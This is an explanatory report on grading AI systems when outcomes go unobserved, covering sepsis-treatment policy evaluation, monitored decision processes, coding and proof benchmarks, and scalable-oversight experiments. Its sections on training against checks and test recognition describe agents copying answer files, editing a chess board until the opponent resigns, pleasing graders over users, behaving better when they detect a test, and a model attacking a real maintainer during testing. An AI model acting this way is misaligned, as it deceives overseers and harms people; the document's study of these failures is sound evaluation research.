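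In one standard estimate, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy. The only patients who matched it were those who had received neither treatment, and they were already less ill. Gottesman and colleagues also plotted mortality against the difference between the dose the learned policy recommended and the dose given. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, but the curves were similar for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small. Lower mortality among patients whose doctors agreed with a policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good.

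Later studies have the same difficulty. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) tested policies on about 2,750 intensive-care stays. One policy trained on hourly decisions had an effective sample size of 48 on hourly records. Another had 341 on records divided into eight-hour steps, because it had fewer chances to disagree with the doctors. The estimated survival rates were 95.8% and 94.1%, compared with 94.1% for the doctors, and both 95% intervals included the doctors' figure. To avoid weights of zero, Sun and Tang graded a version of each policy that followed the doctors' estimated behaviour 10% of the time.

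Sun and Tang also found that the policies with the highest estimated survival, close to 100%, had the smallest effective samples. A researcher who picked the policy with the best estimate would tend to pick one that could hardly be graded from the records. They therefore required a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy, but they had to set that minimum by hand.

The problem also occurs with language models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested two language-model policies on the records of 500 patients. The effective sample sizes were 2.1 and 1.9, and for the second policy, a single patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight.

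When few records are usable, the choice of method can decide the result. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* describes a policy for dosing a sedative. A fitted model scored the policy at 0.39 and the doctors at −0.05, with narrow intervals that didn't overlap. Weighting the records of the same patients gave −0.48 for the policy and 0.28 for the doctors. The effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, and the policy's interval ran from −3.2 to 1.2. The weighted estimate is too imprecise to confirm or refute the fitted model's result.

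Restricting the policy helps. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* gives advice only where doctors had treated similar patients in several different ways. Its policies had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. However, such a policy gives no advice for patients whom doctors all treat alike.

Even a large effective sample doesn't account for unrecorded reasons for past decisions. *ABC's of AI* discusses a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock, which projected 19% lower odds of death if a learned policy had chosen when to start the drug vasopressin. An unrecorded factor, perhaps a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks, could explain a difference of that size if it were associated with both the treatment and death, each by a ratio of about 1.46. A 2026 review, *Artificial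 Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that most results of this kind should serve as hypotheses rather than prescriptions. It recommends testing the models prospectively, with outcomes that measure safety, before they guide treatment.

### Rewards that the learner never sees

Hospital records lack an outcome when nobody took the action, but in other settings the policy can take an action and still not observe how good it was. In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential decisions, the state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) adds a *monitor* to this model, which controls whether the learner sees each reward. Hidden rewards still count towards the policy's total, so in one example the best policy walks to a rewarding cell without switching the monitor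 on.

Many learning methods explore by assuming that an unfamiliar action is good until experience shows otherwise. This can fail when rewards are hidden. In one example, a learner can take a large coin or a nearer, small one, but it sees what they are worth only after pressing a button that earns nothing in itself. Until then both coins look equally good, so such a learner keeps taking the small one because it is closer.

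*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classifies these problems by what a learner could find out. A problem is *solvable* if a single policy is best under every set of rewards that fits everything the learner could observe. Otherwise it is *unsolvable*, and no amount of experience can show that a policy is best. An unsolvable problem is *hopeless* if any policy might be best, as when every reward is hidden.

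Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one route earns a visible 0.6, and the reward on another route is always hidden. The hidden reward could be higher or lower than 0.6, so the problem is unsolvable. If the visible route earned 1, it would be a best choice whatever the other earned. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) aims for the policy with the best guaranteed result, which it finds by giving every permanently hidden reward its lowest possible value. Here that policy takes the visible route, which is certain to earn 0.6 but could earn up to 0.4 less than the hidden route.

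For a fixed policy, setting the hidden rewards to their lowest and then their highest values again gives the worst-case range, but now the policy can widen or narrow that range by visiting more or fewer hidden states.

The value a learner assigns to hidden rewards affects which states its policy reaches. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and the learner counts each hidden reward as 0, every hidden state appears to earn the maximum reward, and training will push the policy towards states where nobody can grade it. Counting hidden rewards as −1 removes that incentive, but the policy will then also avoid hidden states that are harmless.

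## Software and mathematics agents: what automatic checks leave ungraded

AI agents that write software or prove theorems can also face the problem of hidden rewards. Their training rewards and later grades often come from automatic checks, in which a program runs the agent's code against tests or compares the agent's answer with a stored one, then returns a pass or a fail. These checks are easy to run and consistent, but they may exist for only some tasks, which is the gap that coverage measures. They may also examine only some properties of each result, so a task counts as graded even though part of the agent's work went unexamined.

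Unexamined properties make the measured value of e_K too low. Suppose the check never rejects a good result. If p is the share of checked results that pass, and r is the share of passing results that are good in every respect, then

e_K = 1 − p·r

A grader who reports 1 − p as the error rate assumes that r is 1. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a check, 80% of the checked results pass, and half of the passing results are good. The reported error rate is 20%, but e_K is 60%, and the worst-case range for E is 30% to 80%, entirely above the reported figure. If r is unknown, the grader can conclude from the failures only that E is at least 10%.

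*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) reports both gaps in one benchmark. Its agents write small programs, called tools, and can reuse them in later tasks. Of the 64 tasks meant for grading, 51 had an automatic check. Checks existed for 38 of the 40 tasks that involved creating, reusing or revisiting a tool, but for only 13 of the 24 that involved chaining tools together or handling awkward inputs. Most of the missing checks were therefore in the second group, whose tasks are probably harder.

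The checks also covered only the agent's answers, not its tools. When the researchers ran 222 saved tools on five or six hidden inputs each, 215 (97%) got every input wrong. Hand-written tools passed all the hidden tests, so the tests weren't at fault. However, the agents completed only about a third of the checked tasks, so many of the bad tools may come from failed tasks, and the 97% is not the failure rate of tools behind accepted answers.

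### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives an issue and writes a code change, which passes if it satisfies the benchmark's tests. In March 2026 METR reported a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether good work can fail the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

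The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Even with the adjustment, about four in ten of the passing changes would have been unacceptable, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

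Dividing by the human baseline is right if maintainers reject good changes equally often whoever wrote them. METR notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide. METR's confidence intervals also don't account for the baseline's imprecision. The baseline is based on 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would still leave an average gap of about 15 to 29 points.

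Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue, even though the tests were supposed to check that the issue was fixed. METR also applied a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

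Good changes rarely failed the tests. METR counted every change that failed as one that maintainers would reject. When maintainers reviewed a sample of failed changes covering 27 issues, they found a good change for only one issue.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems, so METR doesn't conclude that agents can't pass review. The maintainers also worked without the automated tools they normally use. The study covers part of a single benchmark, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to current agents.

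It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, a pilot from August 2025, had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. The four typically lacked documentation or tests of their own, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue.

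Poor formatting and missing documentation were about as common in the changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. Only four changes passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a test result may carry almost no information about properties the tests don't measure. METR had also chosen issues whose developers had written tests, and it warned that these may be more clearly specified than other programming work. If so, the pilot's results may not apply to less clearly specified work, even for the properties the tests did measure.

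### Requirements that no test covers

In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) read the tests for 25 public APEX-SWE tasks, in which agents connect business and cloud services, to find properties the tests left unchecked. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a result could contain wrong data and still pass. For ten of these, the tests checked some of the content that should match the source data, and for the other three they checked none of it.

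One task asks for a script that uploads a list of users from a file. The researchers wrote three faulty versions. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, because the tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. In another task, a script that should archive support tickets passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the ticket system and produced an empty archive.

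Most of the fully checked tasks call for a single record or number, while 11 of the 13 others call for a collection of records. A test for one value is easier to write than a test for a whole table. The researchers ran faulty scripts in only two tasks and judged the rest from the test code, although a third author later agreed with all 25 judgements. The audit identifies faulty work that could pass the tests but doesn't measure how often agents submit it.

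Hua and colleagues distinguish an *evaluation gap* from a *scope boundary*. An evaluation gap arises when the tests don't check a requirement stated in the task or in the benchmark's own claims. Adding a test fixes this. In the upload task, one comparison between the uploaded rows and the original file caught all three faulty scripts. A scope boundary arises when a requirement belongs to the wider job but not to the task. For example, a risk-assessment form for grant applications needs sign-off and archiving in a real office, but a benchmark that requires only the form can give a valid grade for the form alone.

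Planted errors can also reveal what a check misses. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) changed the most important number in each of 38 finished pieces of work. None of the automatic checks gave any altered version a failing grade. The score stayed perfect in 25 cases. In the other 13, one checklist item caught the error, but the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it averaged many items.

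All these checks had given full marks to correct work, which the developers might have taken as a sign that the checks worked. The finding comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and was testing checks that coding models had generated for it, so it isn't a failure rate for benchmarks in general. But any grader that uses a weighted average will dilute a fatal error. Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole result if a key fact is wrong.

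They also describe checks that are too strict. In one meeting-scheduling task, an agent that succeeds with a small difference in timing or formatting scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing. When this happens, the formula above no longer holds, and the reported error rate can be too high instead of too low.

### From final answers to full proofs

In mathematics, the most common partial check is to compare the final answer with an answer key. A solver who needs the sum of the first 100 odd numbers can notice that the first few sums are 1, 4 and 9, guess that the pattern continues, and correctly answer 10,000 without proving anything. The grader gives this solution full marks, as it would a solution in which two mistakes cancel. Even when the key covers every problem in a test, the grader checks only the last line of each solution.

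According to a July 2025 post quoted by the programmer Willison, laboratories were still reporting results on grade-school problems in 2024, but models quickly reached the top of two harder short-answer tests: MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and AIME, an American competition. The International Mathematical Olympiad requires written proofs several pages long, which AI systems had failed at until 2025, according to Scientific American. That July, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level. Another leading model, Grok 4, scored 11.9%, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

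Grading a whole proof leaves no properties unchecked, but for some time it meant that some proofs went ungraded, because an expert had to read each one. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians had built from their unpublished work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI first counted six solutions and then withdrew one, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reported. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in a second batch that June.

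Computers have since taken over much of this reading. Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows. Writing this code, known as formalising the proof, used to be extremely slow. OpenAI took 17 hours to formalise its 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, based on a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and the assumption that research is 20 times harder.

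By October 2026, AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check a paper.

A person still has to compare the formal theorem with the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3). The example is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. An extra condition that excluded the hard cases would be more dangerous, since Lean would rightly accept a proof of the easier theorem.

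Comparing a formal statement with the intended theorem can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom used Lean to verify the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Understanding the formal statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them, and considered the successful proof by far the best evidence that they were right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and the proof fail.

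### The checked and unchecked papers in OpenAI's release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to post more as it became available.

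The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

A proof that Lean has accepted is correct, but it is almost no evidence that unchecked proofs are. Careless and careful models both have an error rate of zero among accepted proofs, like the awari programs that carried their own database. The two models would differ in the manuscripts that Lean could not accept. It would be more useful to measure how often trying to formalise a finished manuscript exposed a mistake in it. If the manuscripts tested were a random sample, that rate would also apply to the rest.

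Manuscripts with Lean code are unlikely to be a random sample. Formalising a result is much easier if Lean's library already contains the definitions it needs. According to Xena, the library lacks definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and merely stating the conjecture takes over 10,000 additional lines. One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerned Weil classes, a special case of the same conjecture. The known error therefore occurred in a field where an automatic check was unusually hard to provide.

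Still, one sign error is not nearly enough to estimate an error rate. Three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code were withdrawn, so at least 0.8% of them were wrong. Leech and colleagues also count 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, and they describe such repairs as normal in research mathematics. If repaired manuscripts count as errors, at least 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, were faulty.

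Lean code can also cover only part of a paper. Xena looked at 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code always covered the main result. If the same proportion applies to all the manuscripts with Lean code, about 39% of the 722 manuscripts have a formal proof of their main theorem, rather than 45%.

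Calculating how often the model succeeds requires knowing how many problems it attempted. The model made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3%, and fully solved about 5.9%. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results with a Lean proof for each. Those proofs are equally correct whether the model tried ten problems or ten thousand, but its success rate would be very different.

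Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems may have been harder, so the difference doesn't mean that the model had become worse.

The second reason concerns only the unchecked proofs. Suppose a reviewer screens the model's attempts, approves every correct proof and mistakenly approves 1% of the wrong ones. If the model attempted 4,000 problems and the reviewer approved 372 proofs, about 37 of those, or one in ten, would be wrong. If it had attempted only 500 problems, about one of the 372 would be wrong. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but more failed attempts mean more wrong proofs that could be approved by mistake.

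Trying each problem many times would have the same effect, because every attempt could produce another convincing mistake. This problem is limited in the October results because most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). A Lean proof avoids the problem altogether, because the chance of accepting a wrong proof doesn't build up over thousands of attempts.

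### How training against a check weakens it

Developers often use the same kind of check to train an agent and to grade it. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever passed, including results that passed without solving the task. At first, most results that pass may be good, because solving the task is the easiest way to pass.

Suppose that before training, 40% of an agent's results are good and another 2% pass the automatic checks without being good. The pass rate is 42%, and 95% of the passing results are good. After training, 60% of all results are good and another 20% pass without being good. The pass rate has risen by 38 percentage points to 80%, although the share of good results has risen by only 20 points, and 75% of the passing results are now good.

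Testing an agent on new tasks won't reveal errors that the training checks missed if the new tests miss them too. An agent that has learned to submit correctly formatted tables with the wrong contents will pass any new task that checks only the format. The grader needs a check that wasn't used in training, such as maintainers' review of a random sample or hidden tests of the agent's tools.

Shi and colleagues observed an agent that had to prepare two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers, copied them word for word and passed. With other weak checks, an agent could submit a blank template or return the original file unedited and still score over 80%. They also cite an agent that, when told to beat a chess program, did so by editing the board position until the program resigned. In METR's 2025 pilot, some agents found the human developer's solution online, and METR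 excluded those runs.

Training can widen the gap in error rates between tasks that have an automatic check and tasks that don't, even if the agent never cheats. Suppose an agent errs on 40% of both kinds, and training on the checkable tasks lowers its error rate to 10% on those and 30% on the others. A grader who measured equal rates before training and assumed they stayed equal would now underestimate e_U by 20 points. METR suggested in 2025 that training on automatically scored tasks may make agents better at those tasks in particular, which would lead people to overestimate how useful the agents are for other work.

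Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether training also teaches a model to please its grader. This is normally hard to see because the same action satisfies both the grader and the users. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader favoured.

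Because the versions came from one run, the extra training is the most likely cause of the change. But the run included no safety training, and the researchers had taught the models about the conflict, so the results don't show how often a released model would side with its grader in ordinary use. They do show that grades can't establish whether a model behaves well because it follows its users' wishes or its grader's, since both kinds of model earn the same grade wherever those wishes agree. The two may act differently on ungraded tasks, or on properties that the check ignores.

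### When an agent recognises a test

Extrapolating from graded to ungraded states assumes that the policy behaves the same way in both when their features match. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently. Whether the agent recognises a test is then another feature of the state, and the grader usually can't observe it.

Suppose an agent errs on 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and on 10% of other tasks. It classifies 90% of real tests and 5% of real work as tests. Its error rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% on tests and 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55% on real work.

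Matching test tasks to real tasks by subject, length or difficulty doesn't help when an agent can tell that it is being tested, because the agent responds to other cues, perhaps an oddly convenient file or a made-up company name. Even a curve that fits the test results well, such as METR's for task length, would describe only how the agent behaves on long tests. If the agent recognised every test, the graded data would contain no examples of how it acts when it thinks the work is real.

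An agent that gets better at recognising tests can also appear to behave better. If the agent in the example had recognised only half of the tests, its error rate in them would have been 5.5%. A fall from that rate to 1.9% through better recognition would look like progress to the grader, although the agent would behave no better than before once it had decided whether it was in a test.

One case shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off, so the test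 conditions differed from ordinary use.

The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked just as often when the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate alone can't show whether the model believed this and attacked anyway, or still took the target for part of the exercise, which would be a possible excuse.

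When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A grader relying on these answers would have rated its judgement highly but learned little about what it would do. Questions about conduct are therefore another partial check, since they cover a model's answers about what it should do but not what it does.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and more often said they were in a test. They may behave better in general, or only when they recognise a test. A grader could compare how often a model attacked in runs where it mentioned a test and in runs where it didn't. If attacks were equally rare in both, that would favour the first explanation. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the runs without a mention may include some in which the model recognised the test.

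## Human overseers who can judge only part of an AI system's work

When no program can check an AI system's work, a person has to judge it, but people can judge only some of the work they want AI systems to do. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise the rest. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether that code does what the user intended or is safe to run.

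In this setting, the known region is the work people can judge. Coverage is likely to be low, because people most want help with work they can't do themselves and often can't judge either. Developers use people's judgements to train the system as well as to grade it, so a mistake in judging can change what the system does.

### Experiments with hidden answers

Nobody can measure success on tasks that nobody can judge, so researchers imitate the situation with tasks they can. The standard experiment has four steps:

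1. Choose tasks for which the researchers have the answers but the overseer doesn't. The overseer may be a person without the relevant expertise or a weaker AI model.
2. Let the overseer supervise the system, using the method under test, without seeing the answers.
3. Grade the system against the hidden answers.
4. Compare its score with a baseline, such as the untrained system's score, and with the score of a copy trained on the answers themselves.

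The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (score with the overseer − baseline) / (score with the answers − baseline)

If the baseline scores 60%, the copy trained on the answers scores 90%, and the overseer's method scores 75%, the method recovers half of the gap.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran an experiment of this kind with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the expert. Its scores served as the hidden answers. One task was to plan the first experiment for a research project in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, and a grader based on the same model scored them during training. When training used only the grader's scores, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, because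 the model was learning to get higher scores from the grader rather than to write better plans.

At best, this training recovered 39% of the gap. In a second test, where a smaller model wrote short stories, it recovered 8%. Both results depended on the expert's scores, which Ye and Benton used to decide when to stop training. Regularly retraining the grader on fresh expert feedback recovered the whole gap for the research plans and used a tenth as many expert judgements as training directly on the expert's scores. However, recovering the gap only means getting better scores from Opus 4.5, the expert, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether they were good.

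### The objection that somebody could find the answers

These experiments can only use tasks that somebody was able to solve, but researchers are worried about tasks that nobody can. The experiments may therefore have the same selection bias as a test made only of questions that experts agree on. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) accept that their results may not carry over to unsolved scientific questions, which people can't label reliably however hard they try.

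Burns and colleagues describe one way this bias could arise. Language models learn from text that includes writing by people who knew the answers, so a model may already have the ability the experiment is trying to bring out. No such writing would exist for questions beyond any person's ability.

One reply is that overseers who can't judge an answer are in the same position whether or not an expert could. A person with no medical training can't check a diagnosis, even if a doctor can. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recommends tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, along with research problems that people solved only after the model's training data ends. These are good tests of whether a method works when the overseer lacks knowledge, but they can't test whether it works when experts make the same mistakes as the overseer, because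 the hidden answers would contain those mistakes too.

Another reply is that the experiments can at least rule methods out. Jan Leike's essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* compares work on current AI systems to playing a game on easy mode. A team that loses there shouldn't expect to win on hard mode, though winning doesn't guarantee later success. Similarly, a method that fails when the answers are known but hidden is a poor choice for tasks with no known answers, while success is weaker evidence that the method will work on those tasks.

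Researchers can also widen the gap between what the overseer can judge and what the system has to do, and see whether the results get worse. This method relies on extrapolation, so its conclusions depend on how researchers measure difficulty.

### Early results with weak labels and easy labels

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human overseer with a small language model. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers. The tasks were answering 22 sets of two-choice language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer.

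The larger model consistently did better than the small model that had labelled its data. On the language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Rewarding the larger model for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were poor for predicting people's preferences, which developers do as part of training assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for models beyond human ability.

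A model can recover most of the gap and still make many errors. If the small model is 60% accurate and the larger one reaches 90% when trained on correct answers, recovering 80% of the gap means 84% accuracy, or 16 errors per 100 answers. An overseer without the correct answers couldn't calculate any of these figures.

Hase and colleagues studied labels that were correct but covered only easy questions. They put eight or ten solved examples, either easy or hard, in the prompt of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and tested it on hard questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Under six human measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps, easy examples produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples produced over a prompt with no examples.

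The share of the gap recovered fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy questions could still be better for training when labels contained mistakes. In a simulation where hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones once 10% of the easy labels were wrong.

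Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues think the examples instead draw out knowledge the model already has. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect correct answers where the model lacks that knowledge. They also couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions during its original training.

### Later studies of transfer across difficulty

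Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, obtained less encouraging results by measuring how hard questions are for models rather than for people. They used the recorded answers of thousands of language models and a formula from educational testing:

chance that model j answers question i correctly = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. Fitting the formula to the records gives both. For each of six datasets, the researchers sorted the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others.

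Models improved most on groups of questions close in difficulty to the group they had trained on. The benefit shrank as the difference grew, and training sometimes made the model worse. This happened whether the test questions were easier or harder than the training questions, so a model trained only on the hardest questions could get worse at easy ones. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, although the gains varied between datasets.

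Measures of difficulty for people predicted difficulty for models poorly. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. Some of the questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may therefore have been easy for the model, which would make transfer look better than it was.

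How hard a question is for people determines whether they can check the answer, but the model's chance of getting it wrong depends on how hard it is for the model. A curve relating the model's errors to human difficulty could therefore be almost flat in the known region and still be useless for predicting e_U, the model's error rate elsewhere.

The two studies' results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies measured different things. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one, while Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of training on hard examples could come from training on easy ones instead. If hard examples help only a little, easy ones can provide most of that benefit and still barely improve the model.

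The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on problems that correspond to small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger ones, and a reinforcement learning method worked best.

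In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard problems gave average scores less than two points apart, though a mix of difficulties generally did better. This supports training on easy questions, but the teacher gave feedback on each step of an answer, which provides far more information than a person's verdict of right or wrong.

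Since transfer varies this much with the dataset and the training method, a developer can't apply a figure from one study to a new system. Measuring transfer for that system would require answers to hard questions, which the overseer lacks.

### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but each can rule out an answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. Alone, such exclusions can only raise the lower bound on a model's error rate. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama estimate accuracy from them by choosing at random which option an expert considers (*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026).

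Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. The researchers pick one of the answers at random and ask the expert in that field whether it is correct. If the expert says yes, the researchers know the correct answer, and if the expert says no, they record that answer as excluded. Every wrong answer is then equally likely to be the excluded one.

Let A be the model's accuracy and h the share of questions with an exclusion on which the model chose the excluded option. When the model is right, its answer can't be the excluded one. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

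h = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and so

A = 1 − (K − 1)·h

When experts rule out one wrong option out of four, they catch a third of a model's errors on average, so each error they catch counts three times. A model that chooses the excluded option 6% of the time therefore has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 6% = 82%. This is the same idea as weighting labelled states by the inverse of their chance of having a label.

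The estimate is less precise than one from full answers. With n exclusions, its variance is

(1 − A)(A + K − 2) / n

In the example, 1,000 exclusions give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 full answers. A grader needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions as full answers to reach the same precision. This factor is about 3.4 in the example, but 71 for a model with 20% accuracy on questions with 16 options.

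Yin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice exams with known answers. They used GPT-4.1 nano for the mathematics questions and GPT-5 nano for the others. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs, with the spread between runs in brackets. Each run used 300 exclusions, or 120 for the graduate science questions. The combined estimate adds a sample of full answers and gives more weight to whichever source is more precise.

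| Questions | Accuracy with all answers | Exclusions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 77.0% (±12.5) | 78.0% (±1.6) |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 92.7% | 92.7% (±1.5) | 91.9% (±1.1) |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 59.2% (±3.8) | 65.1% (±1.4) |
| Mathematics, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% (±2.8) | 83.9% (±0.8) |

The exclusions gave roughly the right accuracy on average, but single runs on the mixed subjects were very unreliable. The combined estimate for graduate science was too high, mainly because the small samples of full answers were too favourable.

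These tests confirm the arithmetic but didn't involve real experts. The researchers generated every exclusion from the correct answer, so the exclusions were evenly spread and never wrong. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may be biased or unsure and suggest extending the method to deal with this.

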